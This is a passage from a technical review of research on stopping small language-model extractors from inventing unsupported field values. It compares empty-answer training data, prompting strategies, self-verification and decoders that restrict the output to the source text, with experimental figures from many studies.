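Common types may have helped more because the data is skewed, with the most frequent 1 per cent of types accounting for 74 per cent of the entities. If the absent types are mostly rare ones such as "pokemon", few training passages require the model to answer that there is no person or location. The model can then learn that a question about a person always has an answer.

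These are large gains, but F1 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer unsupported items. Some of the empty answers may also be wrong, because ChatGPT could have missed an entity, and training on these would teach the model to omit entities that are in the text.

Extractors may need a large share of empty answers in their training data. In *WhisperNER* (2024), a study of entity recognition in speech, the best results came when about 66 per cent of the entity types requested in training were absent from the speech. Choosing absent types that resembled the present ones worked about as well as choosing them at random, but took more effort.

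The Mastercard data that Huang and colleagues used has a similar balance. The average transaction fills only about 3.5 of the ten fields, so nearly two-thirds of the labels are empty. After fine-tuning, the best version of Qwen 3.5 4B had a precision of 96.7 per cent, so 3.3 per cent of the values it wrote were wrong. Even if all of these were false fills, its false-fill rate would be only about 1.8 per cent, assuming the test records had the same share of empty fields as the whole dataset. For Gemma 3 270M, with a precision of 88.4 per cent, the corresponding limit is about 6 per cent. These limits are low for such small models. But Huang and colleagues didn't train a version without the empty labels, so how much those labels contributed is unknown.

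In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) use "negative" differently, to mean words that are not entities. They trained Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters) to write out the whole sentence and mark these words as well as the entities. Average F1 rose from 59.0 to 61.8, and the share of entities with the wrong type fell from 16.7 to 14.4 per cent. The method helps the model classify names and find where they end, but doesn't teach it to return an empty record. It also makes the output longer, which gives the model more chances to add, drop or change words.

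*DARWIN 1.5* (2024) describes a third approach, training a materials-science model to reject deliberately false information included in its training data. In a pilot test with 100 such examples, the model hallucinated less and its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The test was small and did not involve filling in records from a source text.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to extract. *PubMedCausal* (2026) tests whether models can detect statements of cause and effect in biomedical texts. Fine-tuning generally improved precision, but one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had zero recall afterwards with every prompt tried. An extractor that failed in this way would have no false fills, but it would be useless because it would miss every item it should extract.

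### Labels from a larger model

Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a larger model write them, which is called distillation. These labels vary greatly in quality. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares several ways of labelling the same news sentences for entity recognition. GPT-3.5 produced the worst labels, with a noise share of 45.6 per cent, mainly because it marked many ordinary nouns as entities.

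Newer models do better on some tasks. *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025) reports that medication labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o combined had a precision of 94.7 per cent, but the best disease labels, from o1-mini, reached only 72.4 per cent. The study trained only taggers on these labels, so it doesn't show what a generative model would learn from them.

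A simple filter can remove some of the bad labels. *STAR-OPD* (2026) describes a system that extracts opinions from product reviews. Its developers kept a training example only if the labels had the right format and the thing being reviewed appeared in the text. The second condition did not apply if that thing was the product as a whole. About 70 per cent of the examples passed. Checking the text catches invented names, much as Kastor's check does, but it would miss the ordinary nouns that GPT-3.5 labelled as entities, because they are all in the text.

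The errors that get through can pass to the smaller model. In *HuluOPD* (2026), two small models learned medical question answering from specialist models. When a small model and its specialist both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 72 and 65 per cent of cases for the two small models, up from 55 and 44 per cent before training. In the same way, an extractor could pick up a larger model's habit of completing partial dates.

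A small model can still outperform the model that labelled its data. Trained with frequency-based empty answers, Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 F1 on the seven test sets, compared with ChatGPT's 47.5. Trained without empty answers, it scored 16 points below ChatGPT. ChatGPT's labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the added examples with empty answers.

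### When fine-tuning reduces unsupported items and when it teaches them

Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples from court rulings, and it became much better at leaving out a figure that the text didn't give. But when Li and Liu fine-tuned a model of the same size on about as many financial examples, it began to invent the missing figure almost every time.

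The models behaved differently before fine-tuning. The untuned LLaMA-2 7B often invented answers, so almost any training in the task could help, while Li and Liu's model already left numbers out when it had none. The training outputs also differed. The cleaned court data trained the model to give a figure that was in the passage. Li and Liu's data trained their model in the style of financial reports, and the arithmetic examples they added later didn't show when to leave a number out.

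In Li and Liu's experiments, the content of the training examples mattered more than their number. The version trained on 1,000 examples invented amounts in 82.5 per cent of cases. A version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing did so in 64.6 per cent, but part of this drop is misleading because that version sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. Another version, trained on 3,500 examples that included financial questions and arithmetic, invented amounts in 90.8 per cent of cases.

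Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to reduce unsupported items when the untuned model does the task badly, the text supports every label, and many training records have empty fields. It is likely to teach the model to produce them when labels come from outside the text it sees, or when every training record is complete. The evidence is better for including incomplete records than for removing unsupported labels, because the Kastor comparison changed whether incomplete records were included and kept the filter the same. Vargas and colleagues could have tested both directly by relabelling the 259 discarded samples as empty, training a third model, and comparing all three on new passages that lacked the answer.

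## Experiments with prompts and second-pass checks

Cleaner training data takes time to assemble, so many developers try changing the prompt first. They tell the model not to invent items, let it return an empty answer, add worked examples or ask for supporting quotations. Some also run the model again to check its own list. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though mostly on models that were not fine-tuned for extraction.

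### Telling the model not to invent

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts about fictional characters into condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. They then asked four hosted commercial models 30 questions about each text. The text stated some of the answers, implied others and did not contain the rest.

The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text clearly supported. The stricter prompt told the model to write "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied an answer, and added "Don't make it up." In the table, faithfulness is 100 per cent when a model invents nothing.

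| Model | Stated facts found, standard | Stated facts found, stricter | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The stricter prompt greatly improved ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness, helped another model a little and barely affected the other two. ChatGPT-5-mini also had the largest drop in the share of stated facts it found. On the longest texts it could take, its faithfulness rose from 73 to 90 per cent, but the share of facts found fell from 89 to 72 per cent.

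In a second test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through texts of maximum length. When most of the facts were near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini found 60 per cent of the stated facts with the standard prompt and none with the stricter one, while its faithfulness rose from 80 to 100 per cent. With the stricter prompt, it also got none of the implied answers right. A model that wrote "Not mentioned" 30 times would get the same scores. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". Each score is based on only ten questions, and with a different cluster of facts near the middle the model found nothing under either prompt, so the stricter instruction doesn't explain every failure.

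These figures are weak evidence of how often a small extractor would refuse. The models were all commercial, and the longest texts ran from 128,000 to a million tokens, far more than a clinical note or an invoice. The stricter prompt also combined two changes, forbidding invention and supplying an empty answer.

### Offering an empty answer

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested the two changes separately on 13 models, seven of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the main test, each input was a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but not the replies. The models had to fill in a form with the replies' mood, their main themes and a representative reaction. One version of the form required a value in every field, and the other accepted null or "insufficient_evidence".

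When the fields were required, all seven small models invented answers in every one of 40 trials. When the models could give an empty answer instead, six still invented answers every time, and the seventh, Gemma 4 E4B, did so in 92 per cent of trials. The same change reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers from 100 per cent to zero.

The small models could give the empty answer. In another test, a program forced five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to produce valid forms, which always allowed the empty answer. In about 200 trials, the models never used it for the mood, themes or reaction, but used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

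Usman also added an instruction not to infer the mood and ran ten trials per model. When the form required a value, the instruction made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 stopped inventing values and returned null in every field.

The small models also invented answers in 65 to 100 per cent of trials when they replied in ordinary prose, so the form was not the main cause. The task may also lead to more invention than most, since 12,400 likes suggest a public mood more strongly than a job announcement suggests a birth year. Still, fine-tuned models did much better. After training on card transactions in which most fields were empty, the extractors that Huang and colleagues tested filled few of those fields wrongly. Small models probably learn to leave fields empty from examples, and telling them they may do so is not enough.

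### Giving annotated examples

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt. Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability*, tested it on the Italian records of 897 people with lung cancer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two 7-billion-parameter medical models, BioMistral and MedLLaMA 2, without further training. The models extracted 11 features, such as smoking history and tumour stage, and could answer "not mentioned" for eight of them.

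Corso and colleagues compared a prompt without examples, one with generic examples and one with annotated examples from their own data. In the main group of 711 patients, Llama's accuracy on smoking history was 72, 82 and 87 per cent. On the T stage, which describes the primary tumour, it was 47, 39 and 48 per cent. Doctors often described the tumour without naming its stage, so the model had to apply the staging rules itself, and a few examples didn't teach it to do that. On 54 pathology reports, which recorded the stage in a structured form, accuracy on the T stage was 100 per cent with every prompt.

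The language of the prompt also affected accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on smoking history was 48 per cent in English and 72 per cent in Italian. For PD-L1, a protein that guides treatment, the English prompt was more accurate, at 92 per cent compared with 76 per cent for the Italian one.

Llama was the best of the four models overall, but the paper gives its average accuracy as 0.90 in one place and 0.81 in another. The scores for individual features fit the lower figure better.

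Corso and colleagues report that annotated examples considerably reduced hallucinations about missing features, but they give no figures in the main text. The measure they describe compares the percentage of records that lack a feature with the percentage in which the model reports it missing, so a model could match the true percentage while inventing values in some records and overlooking real ones in others.

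Their second group of 186 patients allows a rough estimate of false fills. The reference had no T stage for 133 of these patients, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right 72 per cent of the time. Mistral scored 0.24 without examples and 0.32 with annotated ones. If these are accuracies over all 186 patients, as the confidence intervals suggest, Mistral gave a stage for at least 66 per cent of the patients with none in the reference, and for at least 55 per cent with annotated examples. These minimums assume that it got every patient with a stage in the reference wrong, so the true rates could be higher. However, the reference came from a trial database, and some of the missing stages may have been in the records, so some of the answers counted as false fills may have been correct.

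### Asking for a quotation before the value

A model writes from left to right, so a quotation that comes first can influence the value after it. If the value comes first, the model may simply pick words that seem to justify it. A prompt for the Okoye passage could combine a quotation with an empty answer:

```
Fill in the record using only the passage below.
For each field, first copy the exact words that state the answer.
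Then give the value.
If the passage does not state the answer, write null for both.
Give dates as YYYY-MM-DD, YYYY-MM or YYYY, and add no detail
that the passage lacks.
```

Fields: name, employer, start_date, birth_year
Passage: Dr Amara Okoye joined the Lagos clinic in March 2019.
```

A correct record has the quotation "March 2019" and the value 2019-03 for the start date, and null in both fields for the birth year. A program can then search the passage for each quotation and reject any that isn't there, such as "born in 1978". If it also required the value's numbers to appear in the quotation, it would reject "1978" even when the model supplied a genuine quotation with it. Neither check tests whether a quotation answers the question.

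Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, found this weakness in practice. Two hosted models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, filled in 76 fields from Chinese records of satellite tests. The records gave a response limit of 65 g but no threshold for aborting the test. When Qwen-plus did not have to quote its evidence, it entered 65 g as the abort threshold in all five versions of the input. When it did have to, it made this error in only two versions, but in both it quoted a real sentence containing "65 g", and the general check accepted the value. Only a special rule that looked for wording about aborting removed it.

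The checks also deleted many correct values, which made up 53 of the 61 deletions across both models and all five inputs. Most of these had abbreviated or incomplete quotations. Precision reached 100 per cent in nine of the ten runs, but coverage fell as low as 89 per cent. Wu and colleagues chose the special rules after seeing the models' errors, so the precision figures are probably too high.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used a hosted model to extract traits of about 410,000 species from an encyclopedia. The program rejected about 15 per cent of the values the model proposed because the quotations it gave as evidence did not appear word for word in the text. In a separate audit of 100 stored records, every quotation supported its value, but the audit left out safety-critical traits such as toxicity.

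Small models may lose more correct values to such a check, because many of them copy poorly. Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025), in *SEER*, asked models to copy the exact words that expressed emotion in a single sentence. Even when capitals and punctuation were ignored, 16.3 per cent of the passages from Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) were not in the sentence. The figure was 15.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen models did better. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

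The extra work of quoting can also make answers worse. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that requiring citations in a question-answering test lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 27 for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, but did not lower it for GLM-5.2. None of these experiments compared quoting before the value with quoting after it, so the advantage of quoting first remains a plausible guess.

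### Asking the model to check its own list

Self-verification rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023), GPT models extracted a list, looked for missing items, quoted evidence for each item and then removed the items that the evidence didn't support. When GPT-3.5 extracted medication names, the removal step raised precision from 92.9 to 94.9 per cent but lowered coverage from 92.8 to 91.6 per cent. All the steps together raised precision to 94.2 per cent and kept coverage at 92.8 per cent, a small gain for at least four model calls per text.

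FETA ("First Extract, Tag Afterwards"), from *Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues, 2026), needs only two calls, and its tests included a small open model. The first call gives the model a sentence and expert guidelines, and asks for a list of one type of item, such as chemicals. In the paper's example, the model lists lysophosphatidic acid but also LPA1 and LPA3, which are proteins. In the second call, the model copies the sentence and tags each listed item with its type. A program then discards anything that isn't tagged as a chemical.

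The table shows F1 before and after the second step, with the same guidelines in both cases.

| Model | Diseases | Chemicals | Genes and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.6 → 71.6 | 70.7 → 74.9 | 80.6 → 83.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 62.4 → 69.5 | 71.0 → 71.8 | 75.8 → 78.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 76.0 | 74.4 → 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5 → 76.1 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 80.8 → 82.9 |

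The second step helped in all twelve comparisons. Asking the model to find and tag the items in a single step did worse than asking only for a list. A prompt with guidelines and one example did better than a prompt with five examples and no guidelines.

With both steps, Gemma 2 9B slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all three datasets. But the Llama model had been fine-tuned on other datasets, so this doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning on the task's own data.

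FETA mainly removes items that appear in the text but are of the wrong type, like the clinic in the name field. It might also remove invented names, because they aren't in the sentence to be tagged, but Shlyk and colleagues didn't count these. The method depends on the model copying the sentence accurately. Sampath and colleagues tried a similar marking task and kept only models with at least 14 billion parameters for the main test, because the smaller ones did badly on simple trial sentences.

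A more basic weakness is that a model checking its own output may repeat the mistakes it made when extracting. Suppose a model invents a birth year in 10 of 100 records. An independent checker that misses a fifth of such errors would miss two, but the same model may miss all ten.

Wu and colleagues saw something like this when they asked each of their models to check the other's output. In three of four inputs, Qwen-plus flagged the abort threshold of 65 g as missing, the same value it had wrongly supplied in its own extractions. It missed both of DeepSeek's errors, while DeepSeek caught five of Qwen-plus's seven and raised no false alarms. Nine errors are too few to show how well checking with a second model works in general, but Qwen-plus's repeated mistake is what one would expect if extraction and checking share the same bias.

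### Prompts on fine-tuned extractors

The experiments above used models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and prompts may work differently after fine-tuning. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to extract labelled phrases, with no instruction in the training prompts. They then tested the models with a normal instruction, the same words in random order, irrelevant text or no instruction. Performance was similar in every case.

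If instructions have so little effect on a fine-tuned extractor's output, adding "do not invent" may achieve little. The result may depend on how the model was trained, though. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) found that, on the related task of labelling table columns, models fine-tuned with one prompt template remained sensitive to changes in wording.

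Neither study counted unsupported items or tested an instruction not to invent them. No published experiment appears to have compared such instructions, empty answers and quotations on a small model already fine-tuned for extraction. Quotations would be the hardest to add after fine-tuning, because a model trained to write only values would probably need new training records that also contain quotations.

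## Experiments that restrict the output to the source text

Even when told to copy from the passage, a model can write something else. A developer who runs the model locally can prevent this by changing the decoder so that it never picks a token that would add text not found in the passage to the extracted value. The simplest version needs no training, only access to the model's score for every possible next token.

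### Blocking tokens that are not in the passage

LogitMatch, a decoder by Semin and colleagues, produces a JSON list of labelled text spans and restricts only the field that holds the copied text. Adapted to the employer field of the Okoye form, it would work as follows.

1. The model writes the field's name and an opening quotation mark in the usual way.
2. For the first token of the value, the decoder allows only tokens from "Dr Amara Okoye joined the Lagos clinic in March 2019." Suppose the model picks "Lagos".
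3. The decoder now allows only what follows "Lagos" in the passage, or a closing quotation mark. The model can write "clinic" or stop, but it can't write "University".
4. After "clinic", the model can continue with "in" or close the quotation. Once it does the latter, ordinary decoding resumes.

Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, write the same rule as a set. If c is the text that the model may copy from and r₁ … rₖ are the tokens of the value so far, the allowed next tokens are

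A = {v : c contains r₁ … rₖ followed immediately by v}.

The decoder keeps the model's scores for the tokens in A and for the token that ends the value, and sets all other scores to −∞. The softmax then gives the blocked tokens zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so that they sum to one.

Blocking words that are not in the passage can make an unlikely value the most likely one. Suppose the model has opened a quotation mark in Dr Okoye's birth-year field, and each year is a single token. The model gives "1978", which is not in the passage, a probability of 0.90. It gives "2019", which is in the passage, 0.02, and all the other words in the passage a combined 0.01. After blocking, only 0.03 of the probability remains and "2019" has two-thirds of it, so the model will probably enter 2019 as the birth year.

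Tokens also complicate the rule, because the model may divide a word differently in its output than in its input, and an opening quotation mark and the first word of a value may form a single token. A decoder that ignores this will block correct values. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. In this method, the model copies the whole passage and inserts tags around the spans, so a tag also shows which occurrence of a repeated name it refers to, which LogitMatch can't do.

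Many tools already restrict decoding with a grammar, but a JSON grammar controls only the form of the record. It can guarantee matching brackets, the right field names and an integer for the birth year, but it accepts 1978 whether or not that year appears in the passage. A context-free grammar, the usual kind, can't require copying if it is written before the developer sees the passage, so the developer would need a new grammar for every passage. Štulc and Drchal point out that the set of strings made of the same text repeated twice is a textbook example of a language that no context-free grammar can describe.

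### What the guarantee covers

If the decoder applies the rule to the whole value and searches only the passage, every value will be a continuous span of the passage. The table shows the result for possible entries on the Okoye form, including the country field discussed earlier.

| Field | Output | Correct? | Possible under the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1978 | No | No |
| Birth year | 2019 | No | Yes |
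| Employer | Lagos University Teaching Hospital | No | No |
| Name | the Lagos clinic | No | Yes |
| Start date | 2019-03-01 | No | No |
| Start date | 2019-03 | Yes | No |
| Country | Nigeria | Depends on the permitted steps | No |

The model chooses between null and an opening quotation mark before the restriction takes effect. The restriction can therefore change which false value goes into a field, but not whether the model fills the field. It may also make the error harder to find, since a search of the passage would flag a value that doesn't appear there, such as "1978", but not one copied from it, such as "2019".

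Restricting the output to the source text also blocks permitted reformatting. The model can copy a date such as "March 2019" and a program can convert it, as long as the program doesn't add a day. Other derivations are harder to move into a program. Turning "Lagos" into "Nigeria" requires a table of places, and the normalised values in Huang and colleagues' card data would need their own rules.

The guarantee also depends on which text the decoder searches. In RecaLLM, which helps models of 7 and 8 billion parameters use long documents, that text includes the whole prompt and everything the model has already written. A model that writes "born in 1978" while reasoning could copy "1978" from its own reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi want the model to be able to retrieve its earlier results, but an extractor should search only the passage.

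Failures are very rare when the restriction is implemented carefully. Štulc and Drchal ran six open models on six datasets, and the output failed to reproduce the input exactly in about 56 of 255,312 cases (0.022 per cent). In each failure, a reasoning model ran out of tokens or never ended its reasoning, which their decoder leaves unrestricted. When they used a prompt instead of the restriction, they lost the 8.5 per cent of spans that could not be matched to a place in the input. However, the restriction did not ensure that the model chose the right spans. On two datasets, the restricted method was only as accurate as the prompt, and on the other four, its errors came from the model choosing the wrong spans.

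### From copy networks to strict copying

Copy mechanisms are older than today's language models. CopyNet (2016) and the pointer-generator network (2017) gave a network two sources for each word it wrote, its vocabulary and the input text. In the pointer-generator network, a learned number g between 0 and 1 sets the balance for each word w:

P(w) = g · P_vocabulary(w) + (1 − g) · P_source(w)

The formula makes words from the source more likely, but a word that is absent from the source still has the probability g · P_vocabulary(w), which is above zero. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore call this soft copying. The copying heads in current models serve a similar purpose without a separate component.

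Strict copying came later, with GENRE (2021), a fine-tuned model that links names in a text to database entries. It had to copy its input token by token and could add only markup. In *Informed Named Entity Recognition Decoding for Generative Language Models* (2023), Deußer, Hillebrand and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuned extractors of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which write a list of entity types and names.

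Deußer and colleagues' results suggest that the restriction matters less once a model has learned the task. After they trained Llama 7B on eight entity-recognition datasets together, the restriction raised its F1 on CoNLL2003 from 86.5 to 90.3. After further training on CoNLL2003 alone, the restriction added only 0.3 points, from 92.4 to 92.8 (both scores are rounded). They ran each experiment once, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The small gain is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' error analysis on the same dataset, which found no errors that a restriction would have blocked.

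The decoder by Deußer and colleagues can still produce a value that is not in the source text, because it looks only at the previous token and not at the whole value. Their claim that it eliminates any risk of hallucination is therefore too strong. In a sentence that mentions the Bank of England and the University of Leeds, the model could write "Bank of Leeds", since "Leeds" also follows "of" in that sentence. A decoder that checked the full value against the set A would block this.

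### CopyGen: when to copy, how far and when to stop

Long extracts are also difficult because a model copying, for example, a contract clause has to get every character right and stop in the right place. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability and CopyGen, an addition to the decoder that adjusts the model's preference for the source text instead of blocking all other output. CopyGen divides copying into three decisions and uses a small trained network for each.

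To determine when to copy, CopyGen counts how many tokens at the end of the output match an unbroken run in the source. If fewer than five match, the model writes normally. Otherwise, a network uses this count and the model's internal state to determine whether to start copying.

The second decision in CopyGen is how many source tokens to copy. Another network proposes a number, which is often too high. When Qwen3-8B copied from scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140.

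The third is when to stop. The model scores the proposed tokens in order, and for each source token x CopyGen calculates the source margin:

Δ = score of x − highest score of any other token

A positive margin means the model would have picked the source token anyway. Most correctly copied tokens have large positive margins, while the errors cluster around zero. The third network therefore adds a correction b between −8 and 8, and CopyGen keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one where Δ + b is zero or less.

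In one example, the model was copying a random key and was about to write a small "p" in place of a capital. The margin for the correct token was just below zero, and the correction raised it above zero. In another, the model stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, and the correction made it continue to the second. Applying the same correction to every token helps little, because some tokens with margins near zero belong to the extract and others lie just beyond its end. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three kinds of real text from 58.0 to 59.5 per cent, compared with 72.9 for the learned correction.

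The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched the target exactly, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral 8B. The random strings imitate private keys. The strict source mask is a simple rule that allows only continuations found in the source.

| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
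| Strict source mask | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

CopyGen raised the average by 18 points without fine-tuning the language model, but its own three networks were trained on examples of the same tasks. When Zhang and colleagues left contracts out of those examples, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3 on contracts, the same as without CopyGen. CopyGen kept most of its gain on articles and code when those were left out.

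Fine-tuning alone did far better, with the largest difference on contracts. Adding CopyGen to a fine-tuned model raised the average by another 4 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the random strings. On real text, the gain was at most 0.7 points. A developer who has already fine-tuned an extractor would gain little accuracy from CopyGen, though it makes copying several times faster.

The strict mask did not improve results on average. It helped both Qwen models with code but made Ministral worse at it. All three models scored zero on contracts with the mask, because they had to put the clauses inside JSON strings, where a line break is written as a backslash and an "n". Ordinary contracts don't contain that sequence, so the mask blocked it. LogitMatch avoids some of this trouble by applying its restriction only inside the copied field, but a decoder for long clauses would also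 have to translate sequences like this one.

These scores count an extract as wrong if it cuts a sentence short or runs on into the next clause, even if every word is in the source, so they don't measure the rate of unsupported text. Zhang and colleagues describe both altered characters and wrong boundaries but don't report how many errors were of each kind, so readers can't tell how much of the 18-point gain came from removing text that wasn't in the source.

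CopyGen would also do little for a form like Dr Okoye's. It starts copying only after five matching tokens, and the output would rarely reach five for a value as short as "Lagos clinic", so the model would usually write the value without copying.

### Guaranteed quotations in CHyD

CHyD, a method by Signé and colleagues, restricts only the quotations in an answer. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The decoder then allows only tokens that continue an unbroken passage from one source document, until the closing bracket. After that, the model can write freely again and quote again later.

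In tests of CHyD on four sets of questions with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, between 98.1 and 100 per cent of the bracketed quotations were verbatim. Without the restriction, the share fell as low as 37.1 per cent, for Mistral Nemo on medical questions. The few failures under CHyD seem to come from tokenisation. A model sometimes wrote the bracket and the first letter as one token, such as "[S", and the decoder did not detect the start of a quotation.

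Restricting the output to the source text made the quotations genuine but not much more accurate. Averaged over the datasets, the share that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 20.1 to 21.4 per cent for Llama and from 24.1 to 28.4 per cent for Mistral Nemo, but fell from 32.8 to 32.6 per cent for Qwen.

In one of the datasets, on aviation and space, about a quarter of the 1,420 questions have no answer in the passage. Signé and colleagues prompted the models to write "No answer" in such cases. They report accuracy and recall for this decision, which can be used to calculate how many of the unanswerable questions each model answered anyway.

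| Model | Answered without the restriction | Answered with CHyD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 59% | 70% |

The task is question answering, but a needless answer is very similar to a false fill. CHyD did not reduce needless answers for any model, and Mistral Nemo gave more of them. This would be expected if the decision to answer comes before the restriction applies.

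For an extractor that quotes its evidence, CHyD could still save some of the correct values that Wu and colleagues' checks deleted because of faulty quotations. CHyD stops the model from abbreviating inside a quotation, but the model can still end a quotation too early or quote a genuine sentence that doesn't support the value.

The restriction made CHyD slower on long documents. Answers on the dataset with the longest passages took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the restriction and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it. The slowdown probably comes from how CHyD was programmed, since Štulc and Drchal measured no slowdown from their restriction, and Whitecross and Rahimi run the check on a separate processor while the model computes its scores.

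### When the allowed names come from a database

Some extractors restrict names to the entries in a database rather than to the words of the passage. This keeps the output compatible with the database, but it can force the model to record a name that isn't in the passage. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (Šakota and West, 2025) gives the example of a text about Carol Dollard, who works for PepsiCo and has no entry in the database. The model extracts this fact correctly without the restriction, but writes that Carol Douglas works for PepsiCo when the restriction is applied.

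BoostCD runs the same model on the text twice, once with the restriction and once without. A second model then takes the text and both outputs as input and writes the final record. Here one output would contain Dollard and the other Douglas. This mismatch suggests that the database has no entry for the person in the text and that the record should leave the fact out. The restricted output is still useful elsewhere, for example to correct "produces" to the database's own term, "product or material produced".

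To teach the second model this, Šakota and West altered 40 per cent of 100,000 training examples. For each altered example, they removed up to three entities from the database and deleted the facts about those entities from the correct answer. This left some answers empty, so the second model also learned to return nothing.

Šakota and West compared BoostCD with SynthIE, a type of model that Josifoski and colleagues had trained on synthetic texts, using the same model size and the same 400,000 examples. On test texts with removed entities, and with the restriction on for both, BoostCD had a precision of 38.7 per cent and coverage of 46.0 per cent, compared with 13.6 and 40.4 per cent for SynthIE. Šakota and West also checked 50 Wikipedia passages by hand. SynthIE produced facts unrelated to the text for 60 per cent of them and BoostCD for 28 per cent. Preference optimisation, which trains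 a model on better and worse outputs for the same text, reduced BoostCD's figure to 8 per cent.

The same comparison might help when the output is restricted to the source text. If a model writes "1978" without the restriction and "2019" with it, the disagreement suggests that the field should be empty. Šakota and West did not test this, and it would not catch an error that appears in both outputs. BoostCD also needs three model runs for each text, although the first two can run at the same time.

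### Models that select spans

A developer can also avoid generating text. *GLiNER* (2023) describes an encoder that takes the requested entity types together with the text as input. It converts each type and each span of up to 12 words into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to calculate the probability that a span belongs to a type. The Okoye sentence has ten words and therefore 55 possible spans. "Lagos clinic" might score highly for "employer", but "1978" never gets a score because it isn't one of those spans.

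If GLiNER scores no span well for "birth year", a program can leave the field empty, though "2019" might still score well enough to fill it. Like a restricted decoder, GLiNER has trouble when changes to the source text are permitted, since it can return "March 2019" but not "2019-03".

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter encoder to extract longer evidence by marking the parts of a research paper that answer a query. The training labels came from Qwen 3.6 35B, a much larger generative model.

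The test set had 100 query-passage pairs in which people had marked the relevant words. The encoder's precision was 65.4 per cent and its coverage was 45.4 per cent, so about a third of the words it returned were outside the marked evidence, and it missed more than half of the marked words. Every word it returned was still copied from the paper. Its F1 of 53.6 was the highest in the comparison. GLM-5, the best of the generative models, scored 48.7, and the model that had labelled the encoder's training data scored 46.7. The encoder's lead over GLM-5 is not secure, because there were only 100 pairs and no measure of how far the annotators agreed.

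Some of its settings would not suit a form. The system drops any span shorter than 10 characters, which removes stray fragments from a paper but would also remove "Okoye" or "2019". It also joins spans that are no more than 20 characters apart, so the result can include words that the encoder did not mark.

The encoder was better at returning nothing when there was no evidence. The annotators had marked no evidence in 53 of the 100 pairs. The encoder returned no text for 60 pairs. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, returned no text for only 35, so it must have returned some for at least 18 of the 53. Slightly more than half of the encoder's training examples had no evidence to mark, which may have taught it to return nothing for such passages. Recski and colleagues did not train a version without those examples, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the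 examples from the effect of selecting spans.

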